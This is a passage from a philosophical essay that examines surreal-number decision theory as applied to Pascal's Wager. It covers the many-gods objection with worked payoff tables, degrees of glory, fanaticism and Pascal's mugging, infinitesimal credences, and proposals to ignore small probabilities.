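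Chen and Rubio's main reply is that a number larger than salvation's utility need not represent any possible good. If an apple has utility 1 and salvation ω, rescaling can turn these into ω and ω² without changing any preference. The number ω² now appears on the scale, but it represents salvation rather than a better reward. Salvation would be swamped only if the person infinitely preferred some other outcome to it, and any accurate representation would then show that preference. Wenmackers (2018), in *Do Infinitesimal Probabilities Neutralize the Infinite Utility in Pascal's Wager?*, also doubts that larger numbers on the utility scale imply correspondingly greater rewards. Michael Rota suggests that salvation need only be the greatest good open to actual human beings, whether or not one can imagine greater ones.

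Bartha considers a reply of this kind and rejects it, asking why human utility should stop at ω when ω + 1 is plainly better. Hájek raises a similar problem for the idea that people have a "saturation point" beyond which further rewards add nothing, since God could presumably have created people with a higher one.

Chen and Rubio can answer Bartha, because ω + 1 represents something better than salvation only if some outcome has that utility. They doubt that it is rational to consider salvation without an apple just as good as salvation with one, but their theory permits this. Expected utility theory adds up payoffs across states, but it does not say that the utility of two goods together is the sum of their separate utilities. A person who thinks an apple would add nothing to salvation can assign ω to both outcomes, and the coin toss will still be worth less than wagering.

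Hájek can still ask why God would set the limit where it is, but that is a question for theology. Jackson and Rogers take this view in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager* (2019). They find the claim that a likely heaven is better than an unlikely one much more plausible than the claim that salvation is the best thing possible. A defender of the Wager who has to give up one of these claims should give up the one about salvation.

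Hájek has since proposed a version that keeps ∞ for salvation but assigns −∞ to damnation. Hájek and Jackson acknowledge that this seems to conflict with Pascal's remark about God's justice to the outcast. So each side has to depart from Pascal somewhere, and Chen and Rubio say they are less interested in interpreting him than in testing their theory.

### Many gods

Denis Diderot stated the many-gods objection in 1746, when he remarked that an imam could reason the same way as Pascal. J. L. Mackie later added Anabaptists, Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin. James Cargile showed how easily such a list can grow by imagining, for each real number, a god who likes contemplating that number more than anything else.

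Only some of these gods threaten the wager. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a rival must offer an infinite reward, which seems to exclude Kali and Odin, and that the rivals must disagree about what salvation requires. Even then, the objection may not help unbelievers. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan considers a god who saves only Christians and a god who saves only Muslims. If salvation is worth ∞, both religions have infinite expected utility, but unbelief has only finite expected utility. To make unbelief equal to them, a critic must add a god who saves only unbelievers. All three options then have infinite expected utility, however improbable the third god is. If the gods also inflict infinite punishments, the expected utility of every option becomes ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

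Duncan rejects this form of the objection with an example. An urn contains 999,999 black marbles and one white one. Someone can choose a ticket that wins salvation if a black marble is drawn or a ticket that wins it if the white marble is drawn. Both tickets have an expected utility of ∞, yet the first is obviously better. The critic's argument therefore depends on absorption, just as Pascal's does, and in a theory without absorption the probabilities matter.

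*Surreal Decisions* considers three gods. Zeus rewards his own followers and damns everyone else. Athena saves everyone. Apollo rewards atheists and damns everyone else, including his own followers. Chen and Rubio call belief in a god like Apollo "Silly Theism" because only philosophers objecting to the Wager bring it up.

| | No god | Zeus | Athena | Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeusian | 100 | ω | ω | −ω |
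| Athenian | 100 | −ω | ω | −ω |
| Apollinist | 100 | −ω | ω | −ω |
| Atheist | 100 | −ω | ω | ω |

Chen and Rubio calculate the expected utilities for two sets of credences:

| | Zeus 0.5, Athena 0.3, Apollo 0.1, no god 0.1 | Zeus 0.1, Athena 0.2, Apollo 0.2, no god 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Zeusian | 0.7ω + 10 | 0.1ω + 50 |
| Athenian | −0.3ω + 10 | −0.1ω + 50 |
| Apollinist | −0.3ω + 10 | −0.1ω + 50 |
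| Atheist | −0.1ω + 10 | 0.3ω + 50 |

The best option is to follow Zeus in the first case and to be an atheist in the second. Worshipping Athena or Apollo is never best, because following Zeus and being an atheist both dominate it. This is true even for someone who is almost certain that Athena exists, since she saves people whether or not they worship her.

Chen and Rubio conclude that the Wager is not "an end run around the evidence", because what a person should do depends on their credences, which should respond to evidence. They attribute the second result to credences that favour atheism.

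That explanation is misleading. Chen and Rubio do not subtract the atheist's expected utility from the Zeusian's, but doing so shows what determines the ranking. The payoffs if Athena exists are the same for both options, and so are the payoffs if there is no god. These terms cancel, leaving

EU(Zeusian) − EU(Atheist) = 2ω × (Cr(Zeus) − Cr(Apollo))

Atheism is the better choice in the second case because Apollo is more probable than Zeus. The credence of 0.5 that there is no god does not affect the result. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.99 that there is no god, 0.007 in Athena, 0.002 in Zeus and 0.001 in Apollo. Following Zeus is worth 0.008ω + 99 and atheism 0.006ω + 99, so this person should follow Zeus. But someone with credences of 0.39 in Apollo, 0.3 in Zeus, 0.3 in Athena and 0.01 in there being no god should be an atheist, despite being 99 per cent sure that some god exists.

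Much of the evidence about whether any god exists therefore still doesn't affect the Wager. An argument against religion that reduces the credences in Zeus and Apollo in the same proportion cannot change which option is better. If Zeus is the only god in the table, any positive real credence in him makes following him the best choice, as Pascal wanted. But evidence about which gods are more probable does affect the Wager. The credence in there being no god would also matter if the infinite parts cancelled exactly and the finite payoffs differed, or if a godless world could contain infinite payoffs too. Mougin and Sober imagine such a world, where unknown laws of nature give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain.

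Duncan reaches a similar result using a very large finite value for salvation. For practical purposes, Christian belief is better than unbelief if and only if a god who saves only Christians is more probable than one who saves only unbelievers. Duncan argues that nobody can tell which is more probable. Scripture provides some support for the Christian god, though Duncan considers it very weak. The other god rewards people for respecting a lack of evidence, which is less arbitrary than rewarding them for ignoring it. Duncan thinks both gods are so improbable, and the considerations so hard to weigh, that the Wager favors neither belief nor unbelief.

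Defenders of the Wager have tried to show that Pascal's God is more probable than the alternatives. Jeff Jordan dismisses outlandish gods because no tradition supports them, and Lycan and Schlesinger argue that an absolutely perfect God is the simplest hypothesis. If they are right, surreal decision theory favours Pascal, but only by relying on the kind of argument his Wager was supposed to make unnecessary.

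In a 2012 paper, Bartha tried to avoid such arguments by proposing that people should repeatedly revise their credence in each god in proportion to how good a bet that god appears to be. Suppose someone begins with a credence of ½ in a jealous god, who saves only his followers, and ½ in a generous one, who saves everyone. Betting on the jealous god has a relative expected utility of 1, and betting on the generous one ½. The credence in the jealous god therefore rises to ⅔, then to about 0.86, and approaches 1 as the revisions continue.

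Oppy objects that this does not work for a "jealous cartel", a group of gods who save anyone who bets on any member of the group. If a person initially finds the cartel more probable than the single jealous god, the revisions lead to the cartel instead. The outcome therefore depends on the person's initial credences, and thus on whatever evidence supports them. It is also hard to see why a good bet should be a reason to think that a god exists.

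### Degrees of glory

In the three-god table, each god treats all his or her followers alike. Many religious traditions instead teach that the afterlife depends on how well a person has lived. Chen and Rubio cite the seven heavens of Jewish and Islamic texts and Augustine's statement that there will be degrees of honour and glory. They model this with two gods who each give good followers ω², give bad followers ω, and damn everyone else:

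| | Zeus, good follower | Zeus, bad follower | Athena, good follower | Athena, bad follower | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeusian | ω² | ω | −ω | −ω | 100 |
| Athenian | −ω | −ω | ω² | ω | 100 |
| Atheist | −ω | −ω | −ω | −ω | 100 |

The columns combine a god's existence with how good a follower of that god the person would be. In Chen and Rubio's example, the credences in the first four columns are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, leaving nothing for the possibility that there is no god. Zeus is more probable than Athena, by 0.6 to 0.4. But this person has only a one-in-six chance of being a good follower if Zeus exists, compared with three in four if Athena does. The expected utilities are:

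EU(Zeusian) = 0.1ω² + 0.5ω − 0.4ω = 0.1ω² + 0.1ω

EU(Athenian) = 0.3ω² + 0.1ω − 0.6ω = 0.3ω² − 0.5ω

Following Athena is better, although she is the less probable god. This can be true even without an infinite gap between the two rewards. If good followers received kω instead of ω², for some ordinary number k, following Zeus would be worth (0.1k + 0.1)ω and following Athena would be worth (0.3k − 0.5)ω, so following Athena would be better whenever k was greater than 3.

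## Tiny probabilities and fanaticism

In the example with good and bad followers, a larger reward made up for a lower probability. A reward that is infinitely better than another can make up for any lower probability that is still a positive real number. Decision theorists have long debated a similar willingness to give up guaranteed goods for tiny chances of enormous finite ones, which many call fanaticism. *Surreal Decisions* does not discuss fanaticism by name, but its theory has clear consequences for it.

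### Finite and infinite payoffs

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism for finite payoffs. Fanaticism is the view that for any finite value v and any positive real probability ε, however small, there is some finite value V large enough that a gamble paying V with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain. For someone who maximizes expected value, the gamble is better whenever V is greater than v/ε. For example, they would prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of more than a trillion units to 1,000 units for certain.

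Nick Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging shows why this is troubling. An unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something far more valuable. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie, so the stranger raises the promise until its value multiplied by Pascal's tiny credence exceeds the value of the wallet. Pascal can resist only if his credence falls at least as fast as the promises grow.

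Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call the finite view "recklessness" and use "infinity obsession" for the view that any positive real probability of an infinite payoff is better than any guaranteed finite payoff. Recklessness leads to infinity obsession, because if a tiny chance of some very long life is better than a guaranteed century, the same chance of living forever must be better too.

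Infinity obsession does not imply fanaticism in Wilkinson's sense. Suppose someone values salvation at ω but thinks no earthly good could be worth more than 100 units. A one-in-a-million chance of an earthly good is then worth at most 0.0001 units, so this person is not a fanatic. But the same chance of salvation is worth 0.000001ω, which is more than any earthly good. Limiting the value of earthly goods therefore does not prevent infinity obsession.

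Surreal utilities do not prevent fanaticism either. For any positive real p and any real r, r/p is also real, so ω is greater than r/p and pω is greater than r. Suppose one act produces a trillion units of earthly good, and another produces none but raises the chance of salvation by one in a million. The second is better by 0.000001ω − 1,000,000,000,000, which is infinite. The surreal theory replaces the ordinary theory's indifference among acts with a ranking in which the chance of salvation comes first. Earthly goods matter only when the chances of salvation are equal or differ by an infinitesimal.

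Beckstead and Thomas describe what it would be like to live by such a ranking. People might have no idea what to do, because almost any act might slightly change the chance of an infinite payoff and nobody can estimate these changes. Or they might act much as before, but for strange reasons. For example, the main reason not to smoke would be that a longer life offers more chances for someone to discover a source of infinite value, and the awfulness of lung cancer would hardly matter. Beckstead and Thomas also imagine a civilization that is almost certain that infinite payoffs are impossible. If its members were obsessed with infinity, they would probably spend nearly everything on looking for them instead of building a utopia.

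### Gods with unequal rewards

Ranking acts by their chance of salvation is simple only if every infinite payoff is the same size. In another version of their three-god table, Chen and Rubio use infinities of different sizes. A higher subscript marks a larger infinity, which no product of finitely many smaller ones can reach:

| | Zeus | Athena | Apollo | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeusian | ω₁₀₀ | ω₀ | −ω₅ | 100 |
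| Athenian | −ω₁₀₀ | ω₀ | −ω₅ | 100 |
| Apollinist | −ω₁₀₀ | ω₀ | −ω₅ | 100 |
| Atheist | −ω₁₀₀ | ω₀ | ω₁₃₇ | 100 |

Suppose the credences are 0.5 in Zeus, 0.3 in Athena, 0.1 in Apollo and 0.1 in there being no god. When the infinite payoffs were equal, these credences favoured following Zeus. Now the expected utilities are:

EU(Zeusian) = 0.5ω₁₀₀ + 0.3ω₀ − 0.1ω₅ + 10

EU(Atheist) = −0.5ω₁₀₀ + 0.3ω₀ + 0.1ω₁₃₇ + 10

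Atheism is better because ω₁₃₇ outweighs everything else, even though Zeus is five times as probable as Apollo. Subtracting one from the other gives the general rule:

EU(Atheist) − EU(Zeusian) = Cr(Apollo) × (ω₁₃₇ + ω₅) − 2 × Cr(Zeus) × ω₁₀₀

This is positive for every positive real credence in Apollo. Someone who was 99 per cent sure of Zeus and gave Apollo one chance in a trillion should still be an atheist. Chen and Rubio use the table to argue that the best religion depends on a person's credences, but the size of a positive real credence in Apollo makes no difference. Evidence could change the decision only by reducing that credence to zero or an infinitesimal. The wager again favours a god almost regardless of the evidence, this time one whom Chen and Rubio consider silly.

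Their second calculation uses an infinitesimal. The credences in Zeus and Athena stay the same, the credence in Apollo falls to 1/ω₁₃₇, and the credence in there being no god rises to 0.2 − 1/ω₁₃₇:

EU(Zeusian) = 0.5ω₁₀₀ + 0.3ω₀ − ω₅/ω₁₃₇ + 20 − 100/ω₁₃₇

EU(Atheist) = −0.5ω₁₀₀ + 0.3ω₀ + 1 + 20 − 100/ω₁₃₇

Following Zeus is now better by almost exactly ω₁₀₀. The atheist's chance of Apollo's reward is worth (1/ω₁₃₇) × ω₁₃₇ = 1. This term appears as −1 in the paper, but the error does not affect the ranking.

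Some infinitesimal credences are too large to have this effect. With a credence of 1/ω₁₀₀ in Apollo, his reward would still contribute ω₁₃₇/ω₁₀₀, which is greater than ω₁₀₀. With a credence of 0.5 in Zeus, following Zeus is better only if the credence in Apollo is below roughly ω₁₀₀/ω₁₃₇.

### Infinitesimal credence in God

Graham Oppy and Wenmackers have both explored whether infinitesimal credences could also defeat the original Wager. Oppy argues that anyone who allows infinite utilities should allow infinitesimal credences as well. Suppose salvation is worth ω, a devout life is worth −10 if there is no God, and wagering against God is worth 0 either way. For someone with a credence of 1/ω in God,

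EU(wager for God) = (1/ω) × ω + (1 − 1/ω) × (−10) = −9 + 10/ω

This person should wager against God.

An infinitesimal credence in God is harder to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that there may be infinitely many possible gods, including Pascal's, with no reason to favour any of them. Treating them equally would require an infinitesimal credence in each. This works well for Cargile's gods, who differ only in their favourite number. It is less convincing for a god supported by scripture or testimony, unless that evidence counts for nothing. The encyclopedia also notes that an infinitesimal credence in God is coherent if the credence in there being no God falls short of 1 by the same amount, though a coherent credence can still be unreasonable.

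Chen and Rubio describe how someone might acquire an infinitesimal credence. In their example, Blaise at first would not sell his ticket for salvation at any price. He then receives "tons of evidence" that it is not genuine, and becomes willing to sell it, though not to give it away. They conclude that he now has an infinitesimal credence that the ticket is genuine.

Ordinary evidence could not make Blaise's credence infinitesimal. Suppose he begins with a credence of ½ that his ticket is genuine, and each new piece of evidence is a thousand times more probable if the ticket is fake. After n independent pieces, the odds that the ticket is genuine are 1 to 1,000ⁿ. For any finite n, his credence is still a positive real number, so he should refuse every offer. To reach an infinitesimal, he would need evidence that is infinitely more probable if the ticket is fake. Learning that his ticket came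 from a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets, only one of them genuine, might be enough. It is not clear what comparable evidence against God's existence would be.

An infinitesimal credence protects against only some payoffs. At a credence of 1/ω, a reward of ω² still has an expected value of ω. More generally, for any infinitesimal credence ε, a reward of 1/ε² has an expected value of 1/ε, which is infinite. So if a mugger's promise of ω fails to persuade, he can promise ω² instead. Pascal seems to have had a similar idea. He thought a game with infinitely many chances, only one of them favourable, was still worth playing for "an infinity of an infinitely happy life". According to the summary of Wenmackers's chapter, Pascal anticipated infinitesimal probabilities and rejected them, for reasons that are not entirely clear.

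The sequence stops if some outcome is the best. In that case, one sufficiently small credence can make the chance of any reward worth less than a dollar. Chen and Rubio's theorem covers only finitely many outcomes, so there is always a best one. But someone who hears of a reward they prefer to all of these must add it to the outcomes. If the new reward is infinitely better than the old best one, the credence that was low enough before may now be too high.

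### The woman who cannot be bribed

Chen and Rubio consider it an advantage of their theory that it can represent such preferences. They concede that their treatment of many gods closely resembles one that Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober published in 1994, in which salvation has a very large finite utility. To show what surreal numbers add, they describe Theresa, who has a credence of 0.6 in Odin and 0.4 in Ra. Each god offers his followers an afterlife worth ω. Theresa values every dollar equally, but no amount of money could persuade her to follow Ra.

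The surreal theory explains her refusal. Following Odin is worth 0.2ω more than following Ra, and 0.2ω is more than any number of dollars. If the afterlife had a finite utility n, measured in dollars, she would convert for any bribe larger than 0.2n, which is $200 million if n is a billion.

A defender of finite utilities could reply that each additional dollar matters less to Theresa, so no fortune is worth 0.2n to her. Chen and Rubio answer by narrowing the gap between her credences. Suppose she refuses every bribe whenever Odin is more probable by any real amount. If the gap is 1/n, following Odin is worth only one unit more, so the finite model implies that all the money in the world is worth at most one unit to her. Narrowing the gap further makes this limit as small as one likes, so the finite model can explain her choices only if money is almost worthless to her.

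This is a good argument that finite utilities cannot represent Theresa. It is a weaker argument for surreal utilities, since one could also represent her choices by ranking options by the chance of salvation and using money only to break ties. It also doesn't show that her preferences are reasonable. Theresa is obsessed with infinity in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. Money cannot change her mind, but a third cult could by promising ω², as long as she gave its god some positive real credence.

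Chen and Rubio admit in a footnote that money could change an agent's mind if her credences were close enough. Suppose she thinks Odin is more probable than Ra by only 1/ω. Following Odin is then worth (1/ω) × ω = 1 unit more, so the cult of Ra can win her over for two dollars. Because Continuity\* requires an exact point of indifference, the theory cannot represent someone who would refuse every bribe however small the difference in credence. Chen and Rubio accept this limitation and point out that finite utilities do no better.

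### The cost of avoiding fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every way of ranking gambles has serious drawbacks. In their main example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years. He then repeats the offer, each time multiplying the years by ten and reducing the probability by another 0.1 per cent. Each exchange looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and will almost certainly die that night.

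There are three ways to respond. One can accept the final gamble, which is reckless. One can refuse some exchange, letting a tiny loss of probability outweigh any gain, which Beckstead and Thomas call timid. Or one can accept every exchange while denying that the last ticket is better than the first, which makes "better than" non-transitive.

The argument also applies to infinite payoffs. Someone who accepts all the exchanges must also prefer any real chance of eternal life to any finite number of years. The devil could also offer infinite rewards, exchanging a guaranteed ω for a 99.9 per cent chance of ω², then exchanging that for a slightly smaller chance of ω³. If the person has these utilities, the surreal theory requires them to accept every exchange.

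Timidity has its own problems. Suppose 10¹⁰ happy years are already close to the upper limit of value. Then a coin toss between 10¹⁰ happy years and an hour of misery could be better than one between 10⁸⁰ happy years and an hour plus one second of misery. The upper limit must also apply to salvation to avoid infinity obsession, so an eternity in heaven could be only slightly better than a long enough finite stay.

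Wilkinson goes further and argues that fanaticism is easier to accept than the alternatives. One of his arguments concerns the ancient Indus Valley civilization, about which historians know little. If fanaticism is false, there are cases in which a risky option is no better than a safe one until we include our uncertainty about how much value that civilization contained, which makes the risky option better. But we know that years of research would remove this uncertainty and that, whatever the research revealed, the risky option would again be no better. Wilkinson thinks it is irrational to choose the risky option in the meantime.

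Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the principle behind this argument counts against fanaticism. Under this principle, an option is no better now if it would be no better whatever one learned. Fanaticism permits gambles that violate the principle, such as the St. Petersburg game. The case of Lin has the same structure, because the stranger's offer was the better gamble beforehand but was certain to look worse once Lin knew what the stranger's ticket had paid.

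Another argument for fanaticism, from Beckstead and Thomas, assumes that events in a distant galaxy should not affect a choice that cannot affect them. Russell shows that this assumption also fails in general. Let W be the number of happy lives that a St. Petersburg game creates. Another coin toss sets X and Y. On heads, X is 1 and Y is 2W − 1, and on tails the values are swapped. X and Y each have the same probability distribution as W − 1, so each is worse than W. If distant events are irrelevant, creating W lives here and W in another galaxy must be better than creating X here and Y there. But X + Y always equals 2W, so the totals are the same.

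Russell finds that weaker versions of these principles can still support fanaticism, but does not take a side. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* has since defended a related argument against Russell's objections, while Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues for a theory that avoids fanaticism.

These arguments use gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, so they do not apply directly to Chen and Rubio's theorem. A simpler principle behind Wilkinson's argument does carry over, namely that adding the same fixed value to every outcome should not change which option is better. With ordinary infinity, if the past already contained infinite value, that value would absorb the differences between the options and erase their ranking. In the surreal theory, adding ω to every outcome leaves the ranking unchanged.

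### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have proposed that people may ignore outcomes whose probabilities are small enough. This protects against Pascal's mugging, according to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*. It also works when the promised payoff is infinite, because an ignored payoff adds nothing to the calculation. However, it conflicts with Chen and Rubio's Independence\* axiom, which implies that improving an outcome with any positive probability improves the gamble.

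According to Wilkinson, Smith argues that people cannot calculate with perfect precision, so a rule of choice must allow a margin of error. If people may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, they may also ignore those with a probability close enough to zero. Wilkinson objects that this new rule would also need a margin of error, and so would the next, until people could ignore everything. Smith's preferred version would not help with the Wager anyway. When a gamble has finitely many outcomes, this version sets the cut-off below the probability of the least likely one, so a one-in-a-million chance of salvation still counts.

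Monton argues that maximizing expected value makes sense over many repeated choices, but a person has only one short life to make them in. Someone who takes a remote chance will almost certainly get nothing for it. Wilkinson finds this plausible when people are choosing for themselves, but less plausible for moral choices, since the gambles of many different people can average out. The Wager is a choice about one's own life, so Monton's argument applies to it even on Wilkinson's view.

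Wilkinson also warns against trusting intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a one per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. A cut-off can lead to equally strange choices. Beckstead and Thomas point out that no increase in a payoff can make up for a tiny loss of probability near the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is one in 100,000 and salvation is worth ω. Someone with a credence of 0.000011 in God should put salvation ahead of every earthly good, while someone with a credence of 0.000009 should ignore it.
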